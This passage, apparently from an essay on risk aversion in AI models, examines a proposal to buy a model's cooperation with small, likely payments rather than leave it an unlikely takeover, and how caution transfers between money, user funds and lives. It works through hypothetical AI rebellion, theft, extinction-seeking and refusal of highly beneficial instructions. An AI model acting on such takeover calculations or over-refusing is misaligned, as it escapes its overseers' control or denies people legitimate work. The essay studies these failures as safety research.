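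Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts the harm of losses but neglects the harm of missed gains. They reproduce a comparison by the broker Charles Schwab covering 1970 to 2014, in which a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a worst loss of 14.0%, and an aggressive one returned 10.0% a year with a worst loss of 44.4%. A client who wanted the aggressive portfolio and got the conservative one has a real complaint. Giving losses more weight than missed gains already assumes a good deal of risk aversion, so it can't serve as a neutral argument for cautious defaults.

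Another problem is that caution about one thing can be recklessness about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose passenger hates being late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. A general instruction to be cautious doesn't specify whether the car should protect the schedule or the passenger. Similarly, a model that becomes "more cautious" about medicine might advise against an operation to avoid complications, or recommend it to keep the disease from getting worse.

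### An AI's resources, a user's money and human lives

In their Forethought proposal for risk-averse AIs, Thornley and MacAskill want caution to transfer as widely as possible across stakes. An AI that is cautious with small amounts of its own money should stay cautious when the prize is control of the universe.

Their standard example uses the CARA curve with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. An AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that people will pay it what they promised. The utility of any huge prize is almost exactly 1, so rebellion is worth 0.50. Cooperation for a payment of x dollars is worth more if:

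0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This holds once x is above about $393, and Forethought offers $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day. With a risk-aversion coefficient 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about $1,000, but people could still buy its cooperation for about $3.94 million.

#### A user's money

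Thornley and MacAskill do not want the AI to be equally cautious with a user's money. They suggest paying the AI in a way that makes it choose as the user would like, as hedge funds design bonuses to stop cautious traders from being too cautious with the fund's money.

For example, suppose the user wants risk-neutral choices, and the AI earns nothing if the user makes no profit, about $29 if the user makes $50, and about $69 if the user makes $100. On the curve above, these payments have utilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The AI is then indifferent between a guaranteed $50 profit for the user and an even chance of $100 or nothing, so it is risk-neutral about the user's profit while remaining risk-averse about its own pay.

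The pay scale works only if the AI wants the payments and expects to receive them. Today's experiments train habits, and in some models, caution learned with the model's own money spread almost fully to a user's money. In those models, the pay scale would have to overcome a habit as well as provide an incentive. Training that distinguishes the model's money from a user's, as some character descriptions already do, seems a more direct remedy.

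Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that shows why the boundary matters. Heads wins $1,000 and tails loses $750. Many people refuse this bet once but would accept a series of 100, which gains $12,500 on average and has only about a 7% chance of an overall loss. An agent with the CARA curve refuses the series too. With a coefficient of 0.01, it would rather lose $68,000 for certain than play all 100 bets, although the worst possible result is a loss of $75,000. Forethought counts this resistance to repetition as an advantage, since expecting many more choices doesn't make the AI less cautious, but it would be disastrous for someone with a long series of good investments to make.

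#### Lives

Limiting the caution to money is harder when an AI wants money for something else. Forethought's safeguard relies on this link between money and the AI's other goals. If a dollar always buys one more paperclip, a rational, well-informed AI that cares only about paperclips and is risk-averse about dollars must be equally risk-averse about paperclips. Forethought therefore conjectures that training an AI to be cautious about resources would also shape its attitude to its ultimate goals.

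The same reasoning applies to an AI whose ultimate goal is saving lives. Suppose $5,000 always saves one more person. A coefficient of 0.01 per dollar then becomes 50 per life, so the utility of saving one person is already almost 1. The AI would therefore choose a 51% chance of saving one person over a 50% chance of saving a million.

Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to combine the kind of risk aversion they propose with the unconstrained goal of maximizing human welfare. An AI with both might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do enormous good, because doing so would slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to cause human extinction to rule out a worse fate. They would rather pair risk aversion with the goal of following instructions within firm limits. The worst outcome for such an AI would be a serious act of disobedience, so its caution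 would give it a reason to obey.

This answers the worry about the AI's ultimate goals, but users will still ask obedient AIs to make decisions about lives. A health ministry might want the vaccination plan that saves the most people on average. Experiments have already found partial transfer to choices about lives in some models. Such transfer would be a defect in the ministry's case, even if the AI's caution about its own resources was exactly what Forethought intended.

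#### Objections to the safeguard

Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish, and a capable AI might give up the preference on reflection. Thornley and MacAskill agree that it seems unwise but reply that it is consistent. An agent with the CARA curve maximizes expected utility, so a dealer can't exploit it the way the dealer exploited the traveller. That removes one reason for the AI to change the preference, but it could still have others, such as deciding that the curve poorly serves whatever it cares about.

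Another objection is that nobody can safely test an AI with a real chance to take over the world. Forethought concedes this and notes that other alignment methods face the same difficulty. It proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. Success would be encouraging, but the gap between $100,000 and control of the world would still be vast. However, the plan has a wide margin for error, because the AI only needs a general tendency to prefer likely, modest payments to an unlikely takeover.

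More caution can make an AI less safe. Suppose an AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 it cooperates, but a far more cautious AI would steal the $10 because success is more likely. Forethought also recognises that the training could bring out a timid, unambitious or easily satisfied character. It recommends testing for such effects and adding examples of admirable risk-averse characters to the training data. Dhoot and colleagues found that their cautious characters became more impatient, which suggests the concern is realistic.

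### Three questions for any case

These arguments leave a developer with three things to establish:

1. Do the domains differ in ways that justify different choices? Relevant differences include how fast the goods lose value, whether a loss is permanent, and who bears it.
2. Does the model's behaviour follow those differences? The developer can change one relevant fact at a time, such as the chance of injury, and see whether the choice changes appropriately.
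3. What scope did the trainer intend?

In the first case, the investment assistant learned to take favourable gambles and now recommends elective surgery more often. Surgery differs greatly from investing, since a patient can't undo an operation and may fear complications far more than a financial loss. Suppose the developer varies the stated risk of complications from 1% to 10%, and varies how worried the patient is. If recommendations for surgery have risen by 15 percentage points in every version, the rise doesn't depend on the risk or the patient's worry. Since the trainer also intended to change only investment advice, this transfer is excessive, even if the transfer ratio is well below the correlation between financial and health risk-taking in humans.

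By contrast, complete transfer is coherent for an AI agent that has its own budget of dollars and GPU-hours and can exchange one for the other at a fixed price. Its developer trained it on small money gambles to be cautious about its resources in general, and it now makes the same choices with GPU-hours as with dollars when the prizes have the same price. People rarely show anything close to complete transfer, but the fixed price removes any reason for the agent to treat the two resources differently, and the developer wanted the caution to cover both.

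A personal assistant that acts as a user's proxy falls in between. Suppose it has learned from the user's investments that they are two standard deviations more cautious than average about money, and now it has to suggest a mountain walk. The trainer wants it to match the user's attitude to walking, which it has never observed. Human data are directly relevant because the task is to predict a person. With a correlation of about 0.4 between financial and recreational risk-taking, the best guess is that the user is 0.8 standard deviations more cautious than average about recreation. Some transfer is therefore justified, but planning as though the user were two standard deviations more cautious would be excessive. About one in five such users would be bolder than average on a mountain, so the assistant should ask before ruling out the harder route.
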